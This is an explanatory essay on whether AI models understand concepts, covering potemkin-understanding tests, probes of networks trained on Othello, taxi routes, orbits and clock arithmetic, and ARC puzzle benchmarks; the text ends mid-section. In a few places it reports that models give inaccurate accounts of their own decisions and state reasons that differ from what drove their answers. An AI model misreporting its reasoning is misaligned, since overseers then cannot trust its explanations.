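Nobody can list every way in which people misunderstand haiku, so choosing a set of questions to serve as a keystone takes educated guesswork. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the researchers for giving no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone. The criticism is fair, though teachers have the same problem when they set exams.

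### Seven models and 32 concepts

For their experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone, reasoning that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood haiku. They asked seven models (Llama-3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, Claude-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) to define 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct.

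The researchers then tested how well a model used the concepts it had defined correctly. In one task, the model had to classify examples by whether they were instances of the concept. In another, it had to write an example that also met other conditions, such as involving friendship and including the word "gravity". In a third, it had to edit an example so that it fit the concept or no longer fit it, for instance by filling in the missing section of a haiku.

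The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the classifying rate is on a different scale. A model that answers yes or no at random will be wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to give random guessing a failure rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. For generating and editing, 0.40 means that 40% of the responses failed. The LessWrong post halves all three rates, which makes the models look better at generating and editing than they were.

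The totals hide large differences between subjects. The table averages the seven models' rates in each domain, after undoing the doubling.

| Domain | Wrong when classifying | Failed when generating | Failed when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory was the subject in which the models were best at classifying examples and worst at generating them. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate one. But generating an example required much more than understanding the concept. For Pareto optimality, which means that no player can do better without another doing worse, the model had to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that it contained exactly the specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes. Some prompts also prohibited repeated numbers. A person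 who understood Pareto optimality perfectly well could still make a mistake on this task.

One of the conditions seems impossible to meet. In a symmetric game, two players who choose the same action must receive the same payoff, yet the prompt could require every payoff to be different across both players. This affects only one concept in nine, so it cannot explain most of the failures. Each model also produced only one example per concept, so a 100% failure rate in game theory comes from at most nine responses.

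The results for psychological biases have the opposite pattern. Models could usually write a convincing example of a bias, but had trouble finding biases in 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the one given by at least two of three psychologists. Judging from a short post whether a stranger is catastrophising is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

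Defining a concept may also be too easy a test to serve as a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might not credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula until we had seen her use it a few times. They therefore simulated stricter keystones that required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. Models that passed were only modestly more likely to answer all ten further questions correctly. This suggests that a few correct uses are weaker evidence of understanding in a model than we would expect them to be in a person. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since even a model that is right 90% of the time would do so only about 35% of the time.

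### Writing an example and then rejecting it

Someone who wrongly believes that haiku follow a 5-8-5 pattern will consistently write 5-8-5 poems and call them haiku. To test whether the models' mistakes were also consistent, the researchers asked the same seven models, plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own example and asked whether it was an instance of the concept.

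On average, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, which Mancoridis and colleagues double to give an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 contradicted themselves about 30% of the time and account for well over half of the total. In game theory, Claude-3.5 did no better than chance. o3-mini contradicted itself least, in less than 2% of cases.

Claude-3.5 also had the lowest failure rates in generating and editing, so consistency is not the same as success. A mismatch between producing and judging is not unique to machines, either. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) points out that psychologists of language generally treat production and comprehension in people as related but different abilities, so a smaller mismatch would be compatible with a human kind of understanding. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) had already made the more careful claim that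 models do worse at understanding than we would expect of people who could produce the same output.

Mancoridis and colleagues used self-grading again in an automated procedure that did not depend on definitions. It started with questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answered one correctly, the procedure had it write five more questions about the same concept and answer them. The model also made a copy of each answer with a subtle error, then graded both versions. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling.

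In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins and then wrote another question, about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked that answer as incorrect.

The researchers call 0.62 a lower bound because the procedure does not count cases in which a model accepts its own wrong answer. That claim assumes that every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding of the concept. But the instructions told the model to mark an answer as correct only if the reasoning was completely correct, so it could reject a good answer over a detail. The procedure would also count a potemkin if a model failed to put a real error into the altered copy and then rightly accepted it.

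Overly strict grading might explain an odd result in the LessWrong post. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer were generally more consistent about their own examples, but no better on the automated procedure. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, scored 0.50, worse than DeepSeek-V3's 0.38. It may have graded more strictly. The researchers could check this by having people mark a sample of the answers to see which grades were mistaken.

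*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs that 13.8% of MMLU questions had leaked into training data. Changing the wording lowered the accuracy of six models by seven percentage points on average. A correct answer to some of the starting questions may therefore show only that the model has seen the question before, which supports the researchers' general suspicion of exams.

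### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test the claim that no human would answer like these models, because they did not give people the same tasks. They reprint examples of failures that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they selected the examples for that purpose. Many other studies also lack a human comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model tests, counted 305 papers without one and 146 with one.

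The LessWrong post argues that plenty of people could recite a definition and fail to apply it, because students memorise definitions to pass exams. This is surely right, since many students can recite the quadratic formula but can't use it to solve an equation. If enough people are like this, a definition is not a keystone even for humans, and a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it is making a mistake that humans make too. The framework would still be valid, but the experiment would need a better keystone.

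The post still expresses doubt that people who could define the concepts would make as many mistakes as the models. People may well make fewer when spotting a slant rhyme, which is a near rhyme such as "shape" and "keep". It is harder to predict how many economics students who can define Pareto optimality perfectly could also build the required payoff tables.

Another finding about people, the illusion of explanatory depth, supports the objection less than it seems to. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this illusion, in which people think they understand everyday devices better than they do. Their volunteers rated their understanding of things like zips and flush toilets, tried to explain how these worked, and then gave themselves lower ratings. So people can feel that they understand something without being able to explain it, whereas the language models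 explained concepts well and then misapplied them. If anything, the illusion shows why we ask people for explanations, since trying to give one can reveal how little they know.

### Newer models and other tests

The models in the potemkin experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the failure rates don't describe language models in general. Tests from 2026 suggest that the gap between stating a rule and using it remains, but depends heavily on the task.

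Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics that they could not recite from memory. Each model read everyday descriptions of an unfamiliar world and inferred its laws. In a new session it turned the laws into rules that someone else could apply, and in another it used those rules to predict what would happen in new situations. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration, so a cart under a steady push moves at a steady speed and stops as soon as the push stops.

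The models passed every required stage in 6 of 15 runs in that world, 6 of 15 with Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in an invented world with four areas of physics. In the invented world, they almost never predicted that a quantity would rise when it should fall, but they often got the amount wrong because they went back to the equations of ordinary physics. A model with no grasp of the new laws should have got the directions wrong as well, so these models seem to have understood the laws well enough to reason about directions but not to keep using them in calculations.

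The study is small, with five runs per model in each world. Zhang relied largely on language models to grade the answers, and a grader that was reliable in one world was not always reliable in another. The models were poor at checking their own work. When an earlier stage contained an error, their reviews reported no error in at least two-thirds of cases.

A model may fail to apply a rule for reasons that have little to do with whether it understands the rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a task in which pairs of sentences had to mirror each other, like the letters of a palindrome. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised, but miscounted by one word in two of the three pairs and scored 0.33. Llama 405B copied its first three sentences in reverse order and scored 1.0. According to the paper, Claude understood the structure, and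 readers of its working would probably agree. But that working is itself a verbal explanation, so we can't use it to decide how far to trust verbal explanations.

Small models can show a much wider gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on short stories about people who may not know some important fact. The model correctly identified the person's mental state 99.4% of the time, but predicted what the person would do only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have given 50%. Like the capuchin Rb, who kept pushing her food into the off-centre trap, the model was relying on something misleading. It may have predicted what a person who knew the fact would do.

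When the prompt reminded the model of the person's mental state, its prediction accuracy rose to 63.2%. The model could therefore use the information, at least some of the time, but did not do so unprompted. The New Caledonian crows did something similar when they ignored an object's weight in choosing what to drop, although they could detect it. A claim about how deeply the model understands therefore depends on whether the model answers with help or alone. When the researchers gave the model a worked answer from a similar story, its prediction accuracy rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

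*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports this kind of gap in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini stated the correct strategy between 18.5% and 33.3% of the time, depending on the conditions, but acted correctly in only one of 135 cases. GPT-5-mini did better, and under one condition its actions were correct as often as its statements. Both are small models, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

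### What a fluent explanation is worth

A dog can't explain what "ball" means, so researchers have to find another way for it to show that it knows. A language model can explain a concept when asked, but it learned from text full of explanations, so a definition of a haiku is among the easiest things for it to produce. Asking for one is like testing the pigeons on the tissue slides they trained on, because a correct answer could come from memory.

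We trust a pupil's explanation of falling because she probably could not have produced it without some grasp of gravity. If she had memorised it from a textbook, we would trust it less and ask her what happens on the Moon. A language model's training data includes, in effect, all the textbooks and many answers about the Moon. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) advises against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs. He recommends asking which tasks a system can reliably do, and he thinks it equally mistaken to dismiss its abilities as parroting.

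Models' explanations of their own decisions also need checking. Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, had nine models make predictions in 15 settings from fields such as healthcare and finance. They compared the factors each model said were important with the factors that drove its predictions. These often differed, even when the predictions were accurate. As Buckner noted, people also give sincere but mistaken reasons for what they do, so this mismatch does not distinguish models from people. But even when a model gives a good answer and a good reason for it, it may have reached the answer in some other way.

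*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models can explain algorithms perfectly yet fail to execute them reliably because they develop separate internal pathways for describing a procedure and for carrying it out. Errors in the output cannot establish this claim about the network's internals, because a single error-prone pathway would produce them too.

A model's definition of a concept is weak evidence of whether it understands the concept, but it is still evidence. If a model defines a haiku wrongly, we have good reason to doubt that it understands haiku. An explanation is stronger evidence when it concerns something nobody has written about and commits the model to predictions that we can check.

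Researchers could apply this to the potemkin experiment by inventing the concepts. They might describe a new kind of four-line poem, with each line naming an animal that could eat the animal in the line before. The model and people who had only just learned the rule would each restate it, sort some poems, write one and repair another. Nobody would get credit for repeating the definition, since the researchers would have supplied it. If the model restated the rule as well as the people did but broke it much more often, for example by putting the mouse after the owl, we could not dismiss the failure as one that people make just as often.

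## Neural networks trained on moves, routes and orbits: looking for a model inside

Wrong answers show that a language model has misapplied a concept, but not what was happening inside it at the time. Researchers can find out more by recording the numbers inside a network while it works, changing some of them and running it again. They can hardly do this with a dog. Brain recordings of dogs hearing toy names picked up a response to the wrong toy, but nobody could change the brain activity for "ball" to that for "Frisbee" and see which toy the dog fetched.

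Some of the clearest evidence comes from small networks trained on a single task, because researchers know what an internal model of the task would have to contain. In four cases, networks learned from board-game moves, taxi directions, planet positions and sums. Their training data did not include the board, the street map, the law of gravity or the rule for adding.

### Reading the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of past moves does not directly show which colour is on a square now.

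Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from a list of the earlier ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that it reliably produced legal moves, even in games with an opening move that the researchers had excluded from training. They had left out every game that began with that move, a quarter of all possible games. The network was therefore not just recalling games, but it might have been relying on regularities in the lists without keeping track of the board.

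To look for the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a simple program trained to read a given piece of information from a neural network's internal activity. The researchers record the activity at many points in many games, label each recording with the true state of a square, and train the probe to predict the label. They then test it on new games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

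score = w · x + b

where x is the list of numbers that make up the activity, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. If the activity were (2, −1), the weights (1, 3) and the constant 0.5, the score would be 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5. A negative score means that the feature is absent. A real list is much longer, but the calculation is the same.

Linear probes did badly at reading whether each square was black, white or empty. More complicated probes got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. Neel Nanda and his colleagues later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when trained to label pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This is a sensible way to store the board, because the same rule for legal moves then works for both players. The finding also means a failed probe is poor evidence that a network lacks some information, since the researchers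 may have looked for it in the wrong form.

### Why a readable board is not enough

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Freeborn (2026) warns in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that people easily confuse these two claims.

The moves determine the board, so a complicated enough probe could reconstruct the board on its own from any good record of the moves. Freeborn reports that similar probes failed on an untrained network, which suggests that they relied heavily on what the network had learned. The success of linear probes is better evidence, because they are too simple to play out a game. Even so, Beckmann and Queloz point out that a program could find the jet streams in a climate model's numbers, and nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

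Li and his colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT used the board by changing its internal activity until the probe read a different one, for example one with a single disc flipped. They kept the list of moves the same. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have memorised what usually followed them.

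Li compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two people call out their Othello moves. The crow begins to call out legal moves of its own. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like their board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Finding the seeds corresponds to a successful probe, and rearranging them to the edit.

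Beckmann and Queloz describe other mechanisms that guide the network's moves alongside its internal board, such as a rule that updates particular squares only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and make moves to edge squares more likely late in the game. Nanda and his colleagues found that the network seemed to rely less on its board in the last few moves, perhaps because shortcuts are good enough when few squares remain.

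### Good directions from an impossible map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and his colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given the start of a route, the networks nearly always continued with a turn that a driver could make. The researchers then worked out what street map the generated routes implied. This map contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over other streets.

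Choosing a possible turn is an easy test because many junctions allow the same few turns, so a network can often choose correctly without representing exactly where the taxi is. A stricter test checks whether the network allows the same onward journeys after two different routes to the same corner, as it would if it had a consistent map. These networks often failed that test. They also performed badly when the researchers forced them to take detours, as we would expect if they had learned common routes better than they had learned the streets.

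### Positions without forces

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G × M × m / r²

where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. A network trained to predict positions could succeed with something like Kepler's ellipses and never represent the force.

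Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated solar systems, using long sequences of the positions of the sun and its planets, recorded at regular intervals. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not encountered. To test whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little more, this time to predict the force on the planet. A learner's tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another is called its inductive bias. A network that already represented Newtonian forces should need only a few examples to predict the remaining forces.

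The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions, the formula it found looked nothing like Newton's law and changed with the sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted in a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on up to 20 billion tokens (the small units that make up the data). The reason remained unclear.

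Heavy and light planets follow almost the same orbits, so the network can infer very little about a planet's mass from its positions. Since the force depends on that mass, the predicted forces could be too strong or too weak, but this would not explain why the law itself changed from sample to sample.

A network that fails this test may still have contained a useful model that the extra training failed to connect to the new task. Researchers could use probes to look for it, but Vafa and colleagues point out that many different things may be readable from a network, and a probe cannot show which of them the network uses.

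The researchers applied a similar test to networks trained on Othello. They made up many small tasks, each of which assigned every board a 0 or a 1 at random, and trained the network on a few examples from each. If the network's learning is based on the board, it should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, but not consistently for lists that lead to different boards. Instead, the networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, even when the discs were different.

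This is consistent with the editing experiments. Othello-GPT used its board to choose legal moves, the task it was trained on. The later test examined whether networks trained on the game would also use the board for something new. Under the definition of depth used here, a network can represent much of the target's structure and still be able to use it only in a narrow range of cases.

Freeborn's own experiment shows how much can depend on what the designer supplies. He trained two versions of a network on some of Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. One version fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky and reproduced its regular cycles, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards, but it contained no orbit. Freeborn built into the other version the assumption that Mars moves around the sun in an ellipse, so it had to find only the ellipse's settings.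 It estimated the length of the Martian year as 687.05 days, against a modern value of about 687, and the eccentricity, which measures how far the orbit departs from a circle, as 0.096, close to the modern 0.093.

Freeborn admits it is debatable how much credit the second network deserves, but points out that Kepler also searched among a limited set of shapes. However, Kepler had to decide to try the ellipse, while the network only had to measure one.

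### Adding on a clock

On a clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Nanda and his colleagues trained a small network to do it on a clock with 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, where 55 + 71 is 13 (126 − 113). They trained the network on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training sum right and nearly all the others wrong, as if it had memorised a list. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others jumped to almost 100%. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a science fiction novel. Nanda and his colleagues examined the network and found that it had developed a general method based on turning numbers into angles.

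An ordinary clock is enough to show how the method works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes A = 270 degrees and 5 becomes B = 150 degrees. The network combines the angles with two standard formulas:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

These give 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees, which is the angle for 2. There is no need to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

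The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and 60 degrees. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score 0.87. With 113 numbers, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network separates them from the correct answer by repeating the calculation on five circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, and adding the scores. On the ordinary clock, a second circle with steps of 150 degrees is enough.

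| Possible answer | Score with steps of 30° | Score with steps of 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

No wrong answer totals more than 1, so 2 now wins easily.

The network lost its memorised answers because its training penalised large weights, the adjustable numbers that connect its parts. A single method for every sum can work with smaller weights than thousands of stored answers need. At different stages of training, the researchers switched off either the parts that carried out the general method or all the others. They found that the method had formed gradually while scores on new sums were still low. Those scores jumped only when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

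Unusually, a test score would have understated what the network had learned here, because it would have hidden a good method that was nearly finished. But the method is narrow. Freeborn, who trained a similar network and saw the same jump, finds nothing to suggest a general grasp of arithmetic. The network cannot add on a clock with 114 numbers, much as a formula for falling objects with 9.8 built into it does not work on the Moon.

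### Two scales of depth

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding in language models. At the lowest tier, a model has a concept, meaning it connects the many ways one thing can appear. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

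At the next tier, a model represents the state of the world by connecting concepts into facts. Some are fixed, such as which city the bridge is in, and others must be updated, such as the colour of a disc in Othello. At the highest tier, a model has a principle, a compact procedure that generates many facts, so it no longer needs to store them separately.

Freeborn is more concerned with how well the parts of a system's understanding fit together. He holds that a system understands a phenomenon if it contains an adequate model that tracks the phenomenon without memorising and can use that model to make predictions. He thinks neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is usually "fractured" into parts that each work for some range of cases, with no small set of principles connecting them.

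In a unified model, success in one case is evidence of success in others. Once the addition network had learned its general method, a correct answer to 55 + 71 was a reason to expect a correct answer to 20 + 30, which it had not been while the network was memorising.

Freeborn gives several reasons why fragments are common. Large networks are flexible enough to fit their data with a patchwork of local rules, and training tends to produce such rules before anything more general. Once the predictions are good enough, there is usually little pressure to reorganise. In the addition network, the penalty on large weights provided that pressure, and it also helped that the task had a simple rule to learn.

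Beckmann and Queloz discuss the Othello and addition networks, as does Freeborn. The other two networks' placements in this table are inferred from how they performed.

| Network | Highest tier with good evidence | How unified |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | State of the world | Partly: one board guides the moves, alongside many local rules |
| Taxi routes | State of the world, incompletely | Fragmented: enough to choose a turn, but no consistent map |
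| Orbits | State of the world, for positions | Fragmented: a different force law for different samples |
| Addition, while memorising | None | Not at all: separate stored answers |
| Addition, after the jump | Principle | Unified, within one task |

The addition network scores highest on both scales but can do the least. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to track 64 squares that change from move to move. The scales mainly measure how a network organises what it has learned, rather than how much there is to learn.

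### Many methods at once in large models

Large language models seem to combine methods of very different quality. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59. One mechanism estimated that the answer was around 92, while others worked out its final digits. Together they gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The model neither recalled a stored answer nor used the column addition taught in school. As with the circles in the small network, several calculations that were inadequate alone together produced the right answer.

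Beckmann and Queloz call such a collection a "motley mix". They also describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the weights that matter for many different inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind made models worse at reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely spared their logical reasoning and their ability to answer questions about a supplied text.

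This technique could help researchers study models that define a concept and then misapply it. They could ask a model to define a haiku and sort some poems, remove the specialised weights, and ask again. If the model could no longer define a haiku but sorted the poems as well as before, it had probably been reciting the definition. If both got worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because the removal may have damaged more than memory.

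A model may also contain a good method that does not determine its answer. Beckmann and Queloz cite two 2025 studies of how models judge logical arguments. The researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed an argument's form, but mechanisms that responded to its content could overwhelm it. Models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument if it concluded that some apples are institutions. A researcher might wrongly decide from the answers alone that the model had no grasp of logical form, or wrongly expect from the mechanism alone that it would judge such arguments correctly.

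### Whether fragments count as understanding

Critics such as Melanie Mitchell and François Chollet argue that language models mostly combine rules of thumb or ready-made procedures, and that this falls short of real intelligence. The taxi and orbit networks are good examples for their argument. If a network uses a different law of gravity for each sample of solar systems, it seems odd to say it understands gravity a little in each.

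Freeborn replies that human understanding is often fragmented too. A physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations, and would probably miss it on the Moon because her sense of how balls move on Earth would mislead her. A chess grandmaster relies heavily on recognising patterns. If these people understand what they are doing, a patchwork of local rules cannot rule out understanding in a network.

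Beckmann and Queloz agree that people rely on shortcuts, but they think people can also override those shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They conclude that language models have some understanding but do not deserve the same trust as people, because we cannot tell from a model's success on many questions whether it used a principle or many shortcuts.

The physicist has an advantage over the orbit network. If she notices that her intuition about the ball's path disagrees with her equations, she can ask which is wrong. The network's training rewarded accurate answers and never required its different force laws to agree. But many people who catch balls have no equations to compare with their instincts, so it would be unfair to judge networks by a physicist's best reasoning.

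The number of rules therefore matters less than how widely they apply and whether they work together. Claude's three mechanisms for adding 36 and 59 support one another, so calling the result a patchwork is not much of a criticism. The orbit network's force laws contradict one another, which undermines the claim that it understands gravity even though it predicts positions accurately.

The case of the apples is closer. People also tend to reject valid arguments when they find the conclusion unbelievable, and we usually infer that their grasp of logic is unreliable in such cases, not that they have none. The same verdict seems fair for the models.

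## Wordless puzzles given to machines

A test without words keeps language models from answering well just by repeating explanations from their training data. In 2019 François Chollet published a collection of wordless puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

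The rules draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the fact that objects hold together when they move, or the difference between inside and outside. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests under the name ARC-AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one of the original puzzles, and about five minutes for one from the harder 2025 set.

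### One puzzle, two rules

Here is a puzzle much simpler than most of Chollet's. Each grid is a row of five squares, and the answer is a single square.

| Row | Squares | Answer if the rule is "the middle colour" | Answer if the rule is "the rarest colour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 (answer shown: blue) | red, red, blue, green, green | Blue | Blue |
| Example 2 (answer shown: yellow) | green, green, yellow, red, red | Yellow | Yellow |
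| New row A | yellow, yellow, red, blue, blue | Red | Red |
| New row B | blue, red, red, green, green | Red | Blue |

Suppose the designer intended the rule "pick the middle colour". The rule "pick the rarest colour" also fits both examples and gives the right answer on row A, so solvers using either rule get the same score there. Only row B shows which rule a solver is using, as the off-centre trap did for the capuchin Rb.

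Models usually receive the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. This lets them use additional rules based on the order of the numbers. If red is 2 and green is 3, a model can sort the squares by number, whereas someone looking at the colours has no reason to think that green comes after red.

### Asking models for the rule

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found that GPT-4 was far behind people on puzzles of this kind. The gap in scores soon closed. After ARC's 2024 competition, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 88% of a hidden set of the original puzzles at its higher effort setting. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. However, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried another hidden set scored 97% and 98%.

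Melanie Mitchell's group then asked whether the models were getting the right answers for the intended reasons (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "above and below". Three models from 2025 had to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. The model scores below are for medium reasoning effort. The human scores come from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as images.

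| Solver | Grids as numbers | Grids as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

The researchers sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule, but Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, where the answer was the middle colour, Claude proposed finding the rarest colours, sorting them by number and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

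Even the best models stated the intended idea considerably less often than people did, so o3's 77.1% overstates how often it interpreted the puzzles as people do. With images, the scores understate this, because the models produced few correct grids even though a substantial share of their rules were the intended ones.

Models often give inaccurate accounts of their own decisions, so the rules they state may not be the ones they used to solve the puzzles. Beger and colleagues checked, and the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This supports the stated rule when other rules would lead to a different grid, but not in a case like row A, where both rules lead to the same grid. The human comparison also has a gap, because the earlier study recorded people's rules only for puzzles they had solved, which leaves out clever unintended rules that led to wrong answers.

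Beger and colleagues do not count an unintended rule as incorrect, and such a rule can be reasonable. A model that sees only numbers may suppose that their order matters, much as Gable the collie may have sorted toys by how they felt in his mouth. But an unintended rule tends to stop working when the grids change. Someone who has understood "remove the top and bottom objects" can do it whatever the objects' size or colour. Experimenters could test for this understanding without asking for a rule, by adding grids like row B and giving the colours new numbers each time.

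The image results are also relevant to models that state a rule correctly and then break it, because much of the problem in this experiment was visual perception. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, and o3 did much better when it could use image-processing software.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, removes the worked examples that ordinary ARC puzzles provide. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few buttons, and in some games it can also select a cell. A model learns from the prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning. It must work out the goal and the rules by trying actions and watching what changes.

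The player is in much the same position as a crow facing an unfamiliar tube, but its task is harder in one respect because the crow can see the meat, while the player can't see its goal. The task is also easier in that nothing moves until the player acts, so a model can think for as long as it likes, and only its actions count against its score.

The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike the others. They checked whether a single program that solved two games could be less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on some of the easy opening levels.

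For each level a player completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions taken by a middling performer among the people who completed that level, and a is the number the player took. A cap limits the credit for being faster than people. If the person needed 10 actions and the model 20, the model gets 25%, and if it needed 100, it would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. A model that finishes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions, it scores 10%.

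A model can therefore complete some levels and still score very low. In the tests at release, a model had to stop once it had used five times the typical human number of actions. If it completed only the opening level of every five-level game, at the slowest pace allowed, it would score about 0.27%. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the figures revised in April, which is consistent with completing many opening levels slowly and almost no later ones.

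ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that any one person solved them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two people had finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but it worked from the official records of play.

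The scores below are from games that the public cannot see, with minimal supporting software.

| Model | When in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

Progress was not steady. Between the first two rows, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

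### A player that keeps its thoughts

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same set of games. The two scores differed because the tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software around an AI model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools during a test.

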